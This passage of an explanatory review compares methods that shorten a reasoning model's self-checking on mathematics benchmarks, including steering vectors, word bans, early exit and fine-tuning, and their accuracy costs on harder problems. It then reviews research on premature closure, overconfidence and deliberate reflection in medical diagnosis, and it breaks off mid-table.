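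This procedure does not distinguish useful checks from useless ones. In the solution that supplied N, at least one doubt was justified, since the model had calculated an area of 624 where the problem stated 288. During use, the program steers at every eligible break, whether or not a check was coming. The model's tendency to doubt is also not much of a guide to which checks are useful. About 60% of the descriptions made just before a check mentioned an answer, compared with 22.5% of those made before an ordinary paragraph. Vitenko infers that models tend to start doubting once they have an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

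### Small losses on easy problems and larger ones on hard problems

On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, VERS cut Qwen3-1.7B's token use by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On MATH-500, it cut token use by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. Vitenko had set a non-inferiority margin in advance, allowing a loss of up to 2 points, and required the whole 95% confidence interval to stay within it. VERS met this requirement on GSM8K but not on MATH-500, where the model's wrong answers rose by about a third, from 8.9% to 11.9%.

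MATH-500 grades its problems from 1, the easiest, to 5:

| Level | Problems | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 105 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 134 | 8.2 |

Level 5 holds 27% of the problems but accounts for about 72% of the total loss. It also had the smallest saving, 24.8%. A developer who tested VERS only on the first three levels would see a loss of a point or less and miss the drop at level 5.

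To test whether larger models cope better, Vitenko used a fitted linear map to convert N for three bigger Qwen3 models. On 400 other problems from the same source as MATH-500, these models used 30% to 35% fewer tokens and lost 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. They had already solved at least 97.8% of the problems, so there was little room for differences between them to show. The largest model's accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 98.4%, which roughly doubled its errors.

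Problems from AIME, AMC and HMMT, another American competition, were a harder test:

| Parameters | Accuracy without VERS | Accuracy lost (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.0% | 7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8 billion | 72.7% | 3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30 billion | 76.6% | 5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235 billion | 83.4% | 5.6 | 22.5% |

Larger models didn't reliably lose less accuracy with VERS. Only the 8-billion-parameter model lost clearly less than the smallest one, and the largest gave about a third more wrong answers with VERS than without it.

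These results make VERS a poor choice for hard problems, where it saves fewer tokens and loses more accuracy. On easy problems, a much simpler method is a competitive alternative. Vitenko also tested a system prompt asking the model to solve problems concisely and avoid repetition, which saved 34.9% of tokens on GSM8K with almost no change in accuracy. On the 322 GSM8K questions that the model found harder, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS left it about the same.

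### The methods compared on the same questions

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the models, token limits and problems differ. Vitenko therefore ran versions of four methods on the same 400 mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, which got 91.4% right when left alone:

| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | 37.6% | 2.94 |
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | 3.12 |
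| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | 5.06 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | 1.62 |
| Word ban at paragraph openings | 24.8% | 2.62 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | 1.75 |
| SEAL, default | 16.4% | 1.06 |

Accuracy fell with every method, although the drop with default SEAL was small enough to be chance. No method was confidently within the 2-point margin. The DEER and SEAL papers reported gains, and the token limit may partly explain the difference. Vitenko allowed 32,768 tokens, twice as many as Yang and colleagues, so the unmodified model had more room to finish and less to gain from stopping early. The word ban's poor result doesn't overturn what Wang and colleagues found for large models, because the ban covered only eight words, about half as many as NoWait's list, and Qwen3-1.7B is smaller than any model they tested.

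Half-strength VERS balanced savings and accuracy better than the word bans. It saved nearly as much computation as banning the words everywhere and lost about a third as much accuracy. DEER saved the most computation and removed the fewest checks, because it doesn't suppress self-doubt before the model stops reasoning. It removed 47% of the paragraphs that opened with a marker of doubt, compared with 99% when the words were banned everywhere.

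Counting such paragraphs can be misleading. On a problem about the area of an ellipse, the English-only count found none under either the ban at paragraph openings or half-strength VERS. But the model kept checking in Chinese under the ban, and with VERS it kept one geometric check that used no marker.

On the competition problems, the same methods saved between 3.7% and 14.1% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's tokens. DEER reduced accuracy the least, by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. SEAL reduced it by 4.3 points and the word ban by 6.5. The 8-billion-parameter model lost between 2.1 and 3.2 points with each method. Again, none of the methods met the 2-point margin.

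### What happens after an answer settles

Early exit assumes that once a model's answer has stopped changing, further reasoning adds little. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found that on mathematics tasks models typically reach their final answer after about 60% of the reasoning steps. But this figure is calculated using the final answer, which an early-exit program doesn't have while the model is still reasoning.

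Vitenko tested what the later reasoning is worth. On 387 questions, mostly from GSM8K and chosen to include many that the model often fails, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned until it had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. This usually took about 540 tokens. From exactly that text, it then continued in different ways:

| After the answer settled | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
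| Return that answer at once | 39.5% | 0 |
| Stop reasoning and write out an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Reason normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Reason with VERS | 53.0% | 588 |

Returning the settled answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with normal reasoning. Letting the model write out an answer reduced the loss to 3.9 points, probably because it can still do some of the reasoning in the answer, but the loss rose to 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong. Four matching answers in a row are therefore weak evidence that a model is right, at least on questions it finds hard.

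VERS cut the later reasoning by 75% with no clear loss of accuracy. This is the best evidence that much of a model's checking can be shortened and still be useful. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 2.7, so the result doesn't prove that accuracy stays the same. Most of the questions were school-level word problems, and VERS did much worse on competition mathematics.

### Training on shortened reasoning

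The methods so far change a model only while it runs. A developer can also train a model to write less, so that it needs no added vector or special prompt. Liu and colleagues combined their milder ban with an existing training method that rewards short correct answers. They blocked low-probability uses of "wait" in the sample solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned to write 50.2% less.

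Vitenko trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the shortest correct solution to each of 6,268 problems, all written by the same model while VERS was steering it. The trained model kept the shorter style without steering. On a mixed set of 1,000 problems, it used 33.2% fewer tokens and lost 0.85 points, and its paragraphs of doubt fell from 21.5 per solution to 1.7. On 400 harder problems, it used 28.7% fewer tokens and lost 1.44 points, though the loss could plausibly have been as large as 2.44. On AIME and AMC problems, it used only 15.7% fewer tokens and lost 4.46 points.

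Choosing short solutions was not enough by itself, because when Vitenko trained another copy on the shortest correct solutions that the model had written without steering, its output barely changed. A third approach trained the model to prefer one solution in each pair, usually the shorter. This saved only 8% to 10% of tokens but kept the loss to half a point or less. It was the only training method that both shortened the 8-billion-parameter model's output and stayed within the 2-point margin on both sets.

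Shortening a model's reasoning through training is also harder to undo than steering. A developer can turn off a steering vector for a difficult question, but a model trained to doubt less does so on every problem. Training only on correct solutions doesn't remove this risk. It leaves out the cases where suppressing a check led to a wrong answer, so the model is trained on many examples in which skipping checks did no harm.

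### Whether missing checks cause the losses

The simplest explanation for the losses on hard problems is that models make more mistakes there and these methods remove the checks that would have caught them. Some of Vitenko's results support this. Random vectors of the same length as N didn't lower accuracy on MATH-500, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause the harm. The word ban works quite differently from steering, yet the smallest model lost nearly as many points on competition problems with the ban (6.5) as with steering (7.0).

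Steering can also cause damage unrelated to checks. With steering at full strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems. When Vitenko raised α from 1.5 to 2 in the largest model, 39% of its attempts ran to the token limit. Hard problems need longer solutions with more paragraph breaks, so the program steers the model more often, and this damage could also grow with difficulty. Word bans have a similar weakness, because a model may need "but" or "another" for ordinary reasoning.

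Vitenko did find evidence that the effects of steering do not build up over a long answer. Vitenko reprocessed 789 steered answers with and without the added vector and compared the probability of each token. Away from the steered breaks, 99.1% of the probabilities changed by no more than a fifth. But as Vitenko acknowledges, no experiment has separated the loss of useful checks from the other effects of steering. Two attempts to steer only the useless checks gave no better results.

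Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can mark the answers. SEAL's gains on programming and NoWait's losses on images suggest that results outside mathematics could be better or worse. These accuracy tests also don't measure whether a model becomes more likely to invent facts or comply with harmful requests. The tested models are open, since banning words and steering require access to a model's scores or activations. Customers of commercial models can usually shorten the reasoning only through prompts and effort settings, and the companies don't publish how much accuracy either method loses at each level of difficulty.

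## Premature closure in medical diagnosis

Suppressing checks makes a reasoning model more likely to keep its first answer. Doctors make a similar mistake, called premature closure, when they settle on a diagnosis too early. Many medical researchers consider it a leading source of diagnostic error. They disagree about its cause, and the cause affects whether more checking would help.

### Four mistakes with one patient

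Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with burning chest pain. He tells the doctor that he has had acid reflux for years and has just eaten a heavy meal. He is also sweating, and the pain began as he climbed the stairs. The doctor diagnoses reflux and sends him home, but the man is having a heart attack.

The doctor could have gone wrong in several ways. The table applies definitions from Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, to this invented patient:

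| Mistake | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Fixes on the history of reflux, which came up first, and gives too little weight to the sweating and the stairs |
| Confirmation bias | Asks whether antacids help but not whether exercise brings on the pain, and blames the sweating on the meal |
| Premature closure | Accepts reflux without seriously considering the heart, so never orders an electrocardiogram |
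| Search satisficing | Correctly finds reflux and stops looking, although the patient has a heart problem as well |

A doctor can make several of these mistakes with the same patient, and they are hard for an observer to tell apart. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, separate the two biases by when they occur. Anchoring affects how much weight a doctor gives to an early piece of information, which in psychological experiments can even be a random number, while confirmation bias affects what evidence she looks for afterwards and how she interprets it. Either can leave her with her first impression, so a study that records only the final diagnosis can't distinguish them. Researchers also define these mistakes differently. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) counted confirmation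 bias as part of premature closure.

Premature closure doesn't always lead to a wrong diagnosis. Prakash and colleagues reviewed 70 simulated emergencies in which newly qualified doctors treated a mannequin, with actors playing the other staff. Two assessors looked for two signs of closure: failing to consider a thorough range of diagnoses and fixing early on one striking feature. They found closure in 55 sessions, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57, so at least 42 sessions had both. Doctors who stop early are often still right, just as most of a model's checks only confirm its answer.

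### The study of 100 diagnostic errors

Much of the later research builds on *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), a study of 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, doctors who specialize in adult medicine. The cases came from quality reviews, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers examined the records and, where possible, interviewed the clinicians.

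They sorted the causes into no-fault, system-related and cognitive. System-related causes include poor communication and inefficient procedures, while cognitive causes are failures in the doctor's thinking. Braun and colleagues explain that the cognitive causes divide into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis. In the chest-pain case, a doctor with faulty knowledge might not know that a heart attack can feel like heartburn. Faulty data gathering might mean forgetting to ask when the pain began. In faulty synthesis, the doctor has the facts and knows what they could mean but fails to put them together.

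Faulty synthesis was the most common cognitive problem. The most common single cause was premature closure, which the team defined as no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty knowledge was uncommon. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) put its share in this study at about 3%, though they question whether such reviews can detect it reliably.

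Most of the errors had several causes. Of the 100 cases, seven had only no-fault causes. Among the other 93, cognitive causes contributed to 74 and system-related causes to 65, so 46 cases involved both. The team identified 548 causes in those 93 cases, or nearly six per case. The doctor in the chest-pain example might have stopped too soon partly because the department was full and the patient's old heart records hadn't arrived. Blaming the error on premature closure alone would leave out problems that the hospital could fix.

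### Judging a diagnosis after the outcome is known

Graber and colleagues knew that every case they reviewed involved a diagnostic error. That knowledge can distort a reviewer's judgement through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it has happened. Researchers have also found this bias outside medicine, and the review *Complexity in simulation-based education* lists studies of legal decisions, financial forecasts and accident investigations.

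Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, measured how strongly knowing the outcome of a case affects the search for errors in reasoning. They gave 37 physicians eight cases and a list of biases, and asked which biases were present in each case. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases in the half of the cases where the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been right, and 3.45 in the half where it implied that the diagnosis had been wrong.

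The physicians also barely agreed on which biases were present. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement, the scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. Inexperience with the subject probably does not explain this, since Zwaan and colleagues recruited members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. However, the cases were deliberately ambiguous, and the physicians might have agreed more on clearer ones.

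In the chest-pain case, an error reviewer's judgment of the decision not to order an electrocardiogram could depend on the outcome. If the patient comes back the next day with heart damage, the reviewer will probably call the decision premature closure. If a later examination confirms reflux and finds a healthy heart, the reviewer may see the same decision as a sensible way to avoid an unnecessary test.

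Reviews of this kind also lack a comparison group. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* that many studies examine only errors, without checking whether doctors reason the same way when they are right. Suppose doctors stop early in 80% of all cases, whether their diagnosis is right or wrong. Reviewers would then find early stopping in 80% of the errors even if it had caused none of them.

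Estimates of how often premature closure contributes to errors vary widely. Braun and colleagues had 88 German medical students explain each of their diagnoses in writing, and attributed 29 of their 304 errors (10%) to closure. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable error and say which of ten biases had played a part, and 58.5% of them included closure. The difference in experience between students and physicians may account for some of this gap, but the physicians also knew how their cases had ended and could choose several biases, choosing about three on average.

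### An experiment with a misleading detail

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one detail of a case and keep the rest the same. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred premature closure from indirect signs, such as an incomplete list of the patient's problems. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, 2026) tried to observe it directly by timing how long people spent reading a case.

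Researchers tested two explanations of how misleading information causes errors. People should read the rest of the case faster if the information makes them settle on a diagnosis early, and more slowly if it makes them weigh two competing diagnoses.

Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates, who had not yet started clinical training, diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case had three versions: one with a misleading detail at the beginning, one with it at the end and one without it. Each student saw only one version of each case, with four cases of each kind. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each screen.

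One case described a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in his upper abdomen. The correct diagnosis was cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. The signs of it were his heavy drinking and, on examination, an irregular liver surface and small spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest. The misleading detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. Two experts gave 1 point for "cirrhosis", half a point for a partly correct answer such as "liver abnormality", and nothing for a wrong one. They also recorded whether a wrong answer was one the misleading detail suggested, such as a return of the prostate cancer.

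| Misleading detail | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of answers matching the detail | Reading time per word (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |

The early detail lowered accuracy by about 59% and the late one by about 38%. Each more than doubled the errors that matched it, so the students were not just confused. Only the early detail significantly reduced reading time. The 11% reduction would save about eight seconds on a 150-word case. The reduction was largest, at 16%, on the physical examination screen, which came right after the history containing that detail.

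This pattern fits premature closure better than competition between two diagnoses. But faster reading probably explains only part of the harm, because the misleading detail also lowered accuracy when it came late, without significantly changing reading time. Accuracy also didn't differ significantly between the early and late versions. A student who reads the misleading detail at the end has little left to skim, so reading time can't show whether that student also stopped thinking too soon.

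The instructions may have made the effect larger. Al Essa and colleagues told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct." They acknowledge this problem and suggest that confirmation bias could also explain the shorter reading times, since a student might look only for evidence of cancer and skim everything else. The students also scored only 0.27 on cases with no misleading detail, so many may have lacked the knowledge to do better even with more time.

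In a similar experiment, described in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) gave six cases to 68 Dutch residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. The residents, who had more experience than the students, spent more time on cases with an early misleading detail than on cases without one. The students may have done the opposite because of their inexperience or the pressure to hurry.

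Staal and colleagues found no sign that residents who made mistakes had read unusually quickly. They tracked the eyes of 19 residents reading cases that came with a colleague's suggested diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, residents who gave a wrong diagnosis took an average of 71 seconds, about as long as residents took when the suggestion was right. Residents rejected a wrong suggestion and found the correct diagnosis in only 22 of 110 readings. In those readings, they took 86 seconds and spent longer looking at the findings that pointed to the correct diagnosis.

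### When a rational doctor would also be misled

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, argues that the students' errors may not show a bias at all. A misleading detail is still evidence, and a perfectly rational doctor would take it into account. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule. In the chest-pain case, it gives:

odds of reflux after the detail = odds before × (share of reflux patients with the detail ÷ share of heart attack patients with it)

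Suppose the other findings make a heart attack twice as likely as reflux, so the odds of reflux are 0.5, and that 60% of reflux patients with this kind of pain have a long history of reflux, compared with 20% of heart attack patients. The history is three times as common in reflux patients, so it raises the odds of reflux to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, or a 60% chance if these are the only two possibilities. A doctor who chose the more likely diagnosis would be wrong about this patient without having reasoned badly.

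Norman reports that an AI model's Bayesian analysis of the cirrhosis case supported his argument. Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence, so it can't explain a difference between the effects of early and late details, but the experiment didn't clearly establish such a difference. Norman's argument doesn't explain the faster reading as easily. A rational student might read less closely after becoming more certain, depending on how much certainty was justified.

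The calculation also shows that a doctor can weigh the evidence correctly, choose the most likely diagnosis, and still stop investigating too soon. Reflux may be the best guess at 60%, but the remaining 40% chance of a heart attack is far too high to send the patient home without an electrocardiogram.

### Bias, misplaced confidence or missing knowledge

Many researchers treat premature closure as a bias that can affect even knowledgeable doctors. Norman describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as taking an extreme version of this position, holding that biases come from mental shortcuts and that education does little to remove them. Many medical educators are more optimistic and teach doctors to recognize their own biases. Martínez and Martínez recommend that doctors name alternatives before committing to a diagnosis and deliberately look for evidence against their leading one. The findings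 of Graber and colleagues support this approach, since premature closure was common in their cases and faulty knowledge was not.

Al Essa and colleagues think premature closure results from a doctor's confidence in an early, misleading diagnosis and is not itself a bias. They also argue that doctors are vulnerable to misleading information because they lack knowledge, especially of the findings that distinguish similar diseases.

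Missing knowledge can look like premature closure. A doctor who doesn't know that a heart attack can cause a burning pain has no reason to consider one. A reviewer who sees that the doctor considered only reflux may record premature closure, although the doctor had no alternative in mind to reject. Braun and colleagues suggest that Graber's team may have misclassified some gaps in knowledge as premature closure because it had less information about how the doctors had reasoned.

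Braun and colleagues also object to the knowledge explanation because closure seems to become more common with expertise. If missing knowledge caused closure, it should become less common as doctors learn more. The evidence supports this objection only weakly, because it measures closure's share of all errors, which can rise even when closure becomes less common. Suppose students make 100 errors on a set of cases, 10 of them through closure, and experienced doctors make 20 errors on the same cases, 8 through closure. Closure's share rises from 10% to 40%, although the number of closure errors falls from 10 to 8.

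The strongest evidence for the knowledge explanation comes from a randomized trial with 91 medical residents in Brazil, reported in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020). One group practiced telling apart diseases that cause jaundice, and the other practiced telling apart diseases that cause chronic diarrhea. For each case, residents listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, then compared their lists with those of experts.

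A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, followed by cases that looked similar but had other causes. The first case was meant to produce availability bias, the tendency to favor a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. On these similar cases, residents who had practiced with the relevant diseases scored 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the others. All the residents had practiced the same method of reasoning, so the advantage must have come mainly from knowing more about those diseases. On cases that didn't resemble the first one, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

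This trial used written cases and tested availability bias rather than premature closure directly. It shows that knowledge can protect doctors from a misleading first idea, but not how many real errors come from a lack of knowledge.

### What each view predicts about more checking

If premature closure is a bias, making doctors take a second look should often help, because they already have the knowledge but failed to use it. If confidence causes closure, a required check should help more than an optional one, since a doctor who feels sure has little reason to start one. If the problem is missing knowledge, a second look will help only doctors who know enough to recognize the alternative, and the others will spend more time reaching the same wrong diagnosis.

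If a hospital asks every doctor to reconsider before sending a patient with chest pain home, a doctor who knows that heart attacks can feel like heartburn may notice the patient's sweating and order an electrocardiogram, while one who doesn't may just ask about antacids again. Requiring an electrocardiogram for every such patient could help both doctors because it produces new evidence even when the doctor has no suspicion, though someone still has to read the result correctly.

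Two of the experiments with Dutch residents suggest that extra time is not enough to prevent misdiagnosis. In the 2020 study of disease knowledge, Mamede and colleagues divided 62 residents into two groups by how well they knew the diseases' distinguishing features. Both groups took slightly longer over cases that resembled one they had recently seen, an average of 79 seconds compared with 76 for other cases. The less knowledgeable residents gave the misleading diagnosis in an average of 0.97 out of four such cases, and the more knowledgeable ones in 0.35. In the 2024 experiment, residents who knew more also resisted the misleading details better without taking longer.

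Neither experiment assigned knowledge at random, so the more knowledgeable residents may have been better diagnosticians in other ways. The results also do not show that extra thought is useless. According to the 2020 study, a doctor may need to reflect further to overcome a misleading first impression, but this succeeds only if the doctor has the right knowledge.

According to the paper on the Brazilian trial, courses that train doctors to recognize biases have so far made them more aware of biases, but error rates stayed the same whenever researchers measured them. This is evidence against the view that doctors can learn to avoid premature closure by studying it. It is weaker evidence against required checks, because a doctor can know what premature closure is and still fail to notice it in her own diagnosis. Trials that make doctors reconsider a specific case test the value of a second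 look more directly.

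## Diagnostic overconfidence and whether reflection cures it

Doctors who decide when to reconsider a diagnosis usually do so when they feel unsure. This catches errors only if they feel less sure of their wrong diagnoses than of their right ones. Often they don't, so researchers have tried several remedies, including structured reflection, feedback and instructions to slow down.

### Accuracy and calibration

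Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated doctor says she is 80% sure, she is right about 80% of the time. An overconfident doctor is right less often than she expects, and an underconfident one more often.

Suppose three doctors each diagnose 100 patients:

| Doctor | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
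|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60% | −30 points |
| B | 60 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 60 | 90% | +30 points |

Doctor A is the most accurate but badly calibrated, and she will probably order tests she doesn't need. Doctor B is wrong four times in ten, but on average her confidence matches her accuracy. Doctor C is wrong just as often as Doctor B but expects to be wrong only one time in ten.

These averages don't show whether a doctor can tell her good diagnoses from her bad ones. If Doctor B says 60% for every patient, her confidence doesn't help her choose whom to re-examine. But she might instead say 90% for 50 patients and get 45 of them right, and say 30% for the other 50 and get 15 right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are still both 60%, but 35 of her 40 mistakes are now among the patients she doubts, so she could find most of her mistakes by rechecking those 50 patients.

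Like Doctor C, people tend to be overconfident. *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge* (Cassam, 2017) cites experiments with multiple-choice questions in which people who said they were 100% sure were right 80% of the time, and those who said they were 90% sure were right 70% of the time.

### Why doctors seldom learn of their mistakes

Graber, who led the study of 100 diagnostic errors, later co-wrote *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Berner and Graber, 2008). Doctors make most diagnoses through quick, automatic thinking, and Berner and Graber argue that overconfidence is a major cause of doctors' errors, partly because they seldom find out when they were wrong.

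The doctor who sent the man with chest pain home with a diagnosis of reflux may never learn that she was wrong. If he collapses two days later, an ambulance may take him to a different hospital, and she will remember him as one more reflux patient. Autopsy studies cited by Cassam consistently put the rate of diagnostic error at 10% to 15%. If a doctor is wrong about 10 of 100 patients but hears about only two of them, she will think she is right 98% of the time. She can therefore be overconfident without being arrogant or careless.

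Berner and Graber also blame arrogance and complacency, which they connect with doctors' tendency to ignore guidelines and decision-support tools. Cassam addresses this part of their argument and doubts that telling doctors about their overconfidence would cure it. An overconfident doctor is likely to be overconfident in judging herself too, which makes the problem harder for her to notice. Cassam adds that the argument needs a plausible explanation of how overconfidence leads to error, not just a correlation between the two. The most obvious explanation is that a doctor who feels sure doesn't order the test that would have proved her wrong.

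Experience alone may not correct diagnostic overconfidence. In *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons*, Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues (2020) asked 278 specialists to estimate the probability that each of 50 statements was true, and scored the estimates from 0 to 100. The average score was 59.1 for doctors aged 34 or under, 63.0 for those aged 52 to 59, and 59.6 for those aged 60 or over. But the statements covered general knowledge, such as whether the Euphrates runs through Baghdad, so the scores are weak evidence about diagnosis.

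### Confidence on easier and harder cases

A 2013 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, discussed in *Bold and Wrong*, an article for doctors from the malpractice insurer CRICO, measured physicians' confidence in their diagnoses. The team gave 118 American internists, recruited from an online community, four written cases each, two easier and two harder. Each case had four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After each stage, the physicians named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

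| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points from the easier cases to the harder ones, while confidence fell by less than one point on the scale. If a rating of 7.2 means 72%, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. The conversion is rough, since a physician who marks 7 may not mean a 70% chance of being right, but under any reasonable interpretation a rating of 6.4 is too high for an accuracy of 5.8%.

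Before they saw the definitive test, the physicians also said what further help they would want. The more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested. They asked for more reference materials on the harder cases but, as CRICO reports, they mostly didn't ask for more tests or consultations. Meyer's team concluded that physicians might fail to request help when they need it most.

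This result is consistent with overconfidence leading to error, but doesn't prove it. The study didn't control how confident the physicians felt, so another factor, such as their habits or knowledge, could explain both high confidence and few requests. There were only two cases at each level of difficulty, and no real patient would suffer from a missed test. The result also doesn't show that further tests would have helped, because a physician who has no idea what the disease is may order the wrong ones.

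### How deliberate reflection works

Mamede and others developed a procedure called deliberate reflection, which makes a doctor look for evidence against her own diagnosis. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a version in which the doctor reads the case and gives an initial diagnosis. She then lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and those she would expect to see but doesn't. Next she names alternative diagnoses and makes the same lists for each.

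For the man with chest pain, the lists might look like this:

| Diagnosis | Findings for it | Findings against it | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | Burning pain, years of reflux, heavy meal | Sweating, pain that began on the stairs | Pain that gets worse when he lies down |
| Heart attack | Sweating, pain that began on the stairs, age 58 | Similar burning pain in the past | Pain that spreads to the arm or jaw |

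The doctor already had all of this information. When she writes it down, she sees that the two findings she had ignored both suggest a heart problem.

*Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) describes an early trial in which 42 Brazilian residents diagnosed 16 simple and complex cases. The researchers told them to rely on pattern recognition for some cases and to reflect on others. Reflection made no significant difference overall, but it improved accuracy on the complex cases. On the simple cases, first impressions were just as accurate.

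Later trials used cases designed to mislead. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) reports that second-year residents tended to give a diagnosis they had recently seen to patients who only resembled the earlier ones. Both first-year and second-year residents became more accurate when they went back over the cases with structured reflection. Because everyone reflected on the second pass, some of the improvement may have come from having another attempt.

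Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012) asked 34 residents and 50 medical students in Rotterdam to diagnose cases that contained a conspicuous but irrelevant finding. Residents scored 2.09 with reflection and 1.71 without it, an improvement of about 22%, but the students didn't improve.

### Better diagnoses with the same overconfidence

None of these trials measured whether reflection also makes doctors better judges of their own accuracy. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, expected it to. Earlier psychological research had found that people became less overconfident when they had to give reasons why their answer might be wrong.

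The team showed 61 final-year Brazilian medical students 12 photographs of skin conditions, including psoriasis, leprosy and melanoma. The students had 30 seconds to give a diagnosis and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For the next three and a half minutes, 33 of them listed the visual signs for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives. The other 28 looked for unrelated medical terms in a word puzzle. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating, which the team converted to a percentage.

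| | Word puzzle | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 40.5% | 46.0% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Final confidence | 58.9% | 64.3% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 15 points |

The difference in final accuracy was statistically significant, but the differences in confidence and calibration were not. The 11-point accuracy gap is also less impressive than it looks, because about half of it existed before anyone reflected and the puzzle group got slightly worse. The study assigned whole groups of students by hospital rotation instead of randomizing individuals, which may explain the different starting points.

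Students who reflected gained 3.8 points for 42 minutes of reflection, or roughly half an additional photograph diagnosed correctly per student, on average. That is about an hour and a half of reflection for each additional correct diagnosis. Spending that long could be worthwhile to catch a melanoma, but no clinic could do it for every rash.

The team then compared the six photographs that students found easiest with the six they found hardest. On the harder ones, students who reflected were right 22.7% of the time, but their confidence averaged 59.3%. Their overconfidence of 37 points was about the same as the puzzle group's 35. On the easier photographs, they were right 76.8% of the time and slightly underconfident. At the end, students estimated how many photographs they had diagnosed correctly, but their estimates were not reliably related to their results in either group.

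Costa Filho and colleagues suggest that calibration depends on knowledge. A student who can't recognize leprosy may also be unable to recognize that her alternative diagnosis is a poor fit. Knowing the limits of her knowledge would be more useful to her than a small gain in accuracy, because she could refer the patient to a dermatologist, but reflection didn't give students this awareness.

### Telling doctors when they are wrong

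If doctors are overconfident because they don't hear about their mistakes, telling them should help. *How should physicians hear back about their diagnostic errors?* (Meyer and Singh, 2019) argues for such feedback and warns that high confidence can lead doctors to order too few tests, and low confidence too many.

In an earlier experiment, Nederhand and colleagues found that feedback improved calibration, but their cases were easy. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) used harder cases in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 69 Dutch residents in general practice to diagnose 12 written cases with or without feedback. After each case, the feedback group compared their own diagnosis with the correct one. Accuracy averaged only 42%, so residents had many mistakes to learn from.

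Feedback didn't significantly improve calibration. Overconfidence, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the maximum, averaged 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratings for right and wrong diagnoses suggest that what feedback did change was unhelpful:

| Average confidence (1 to 9) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
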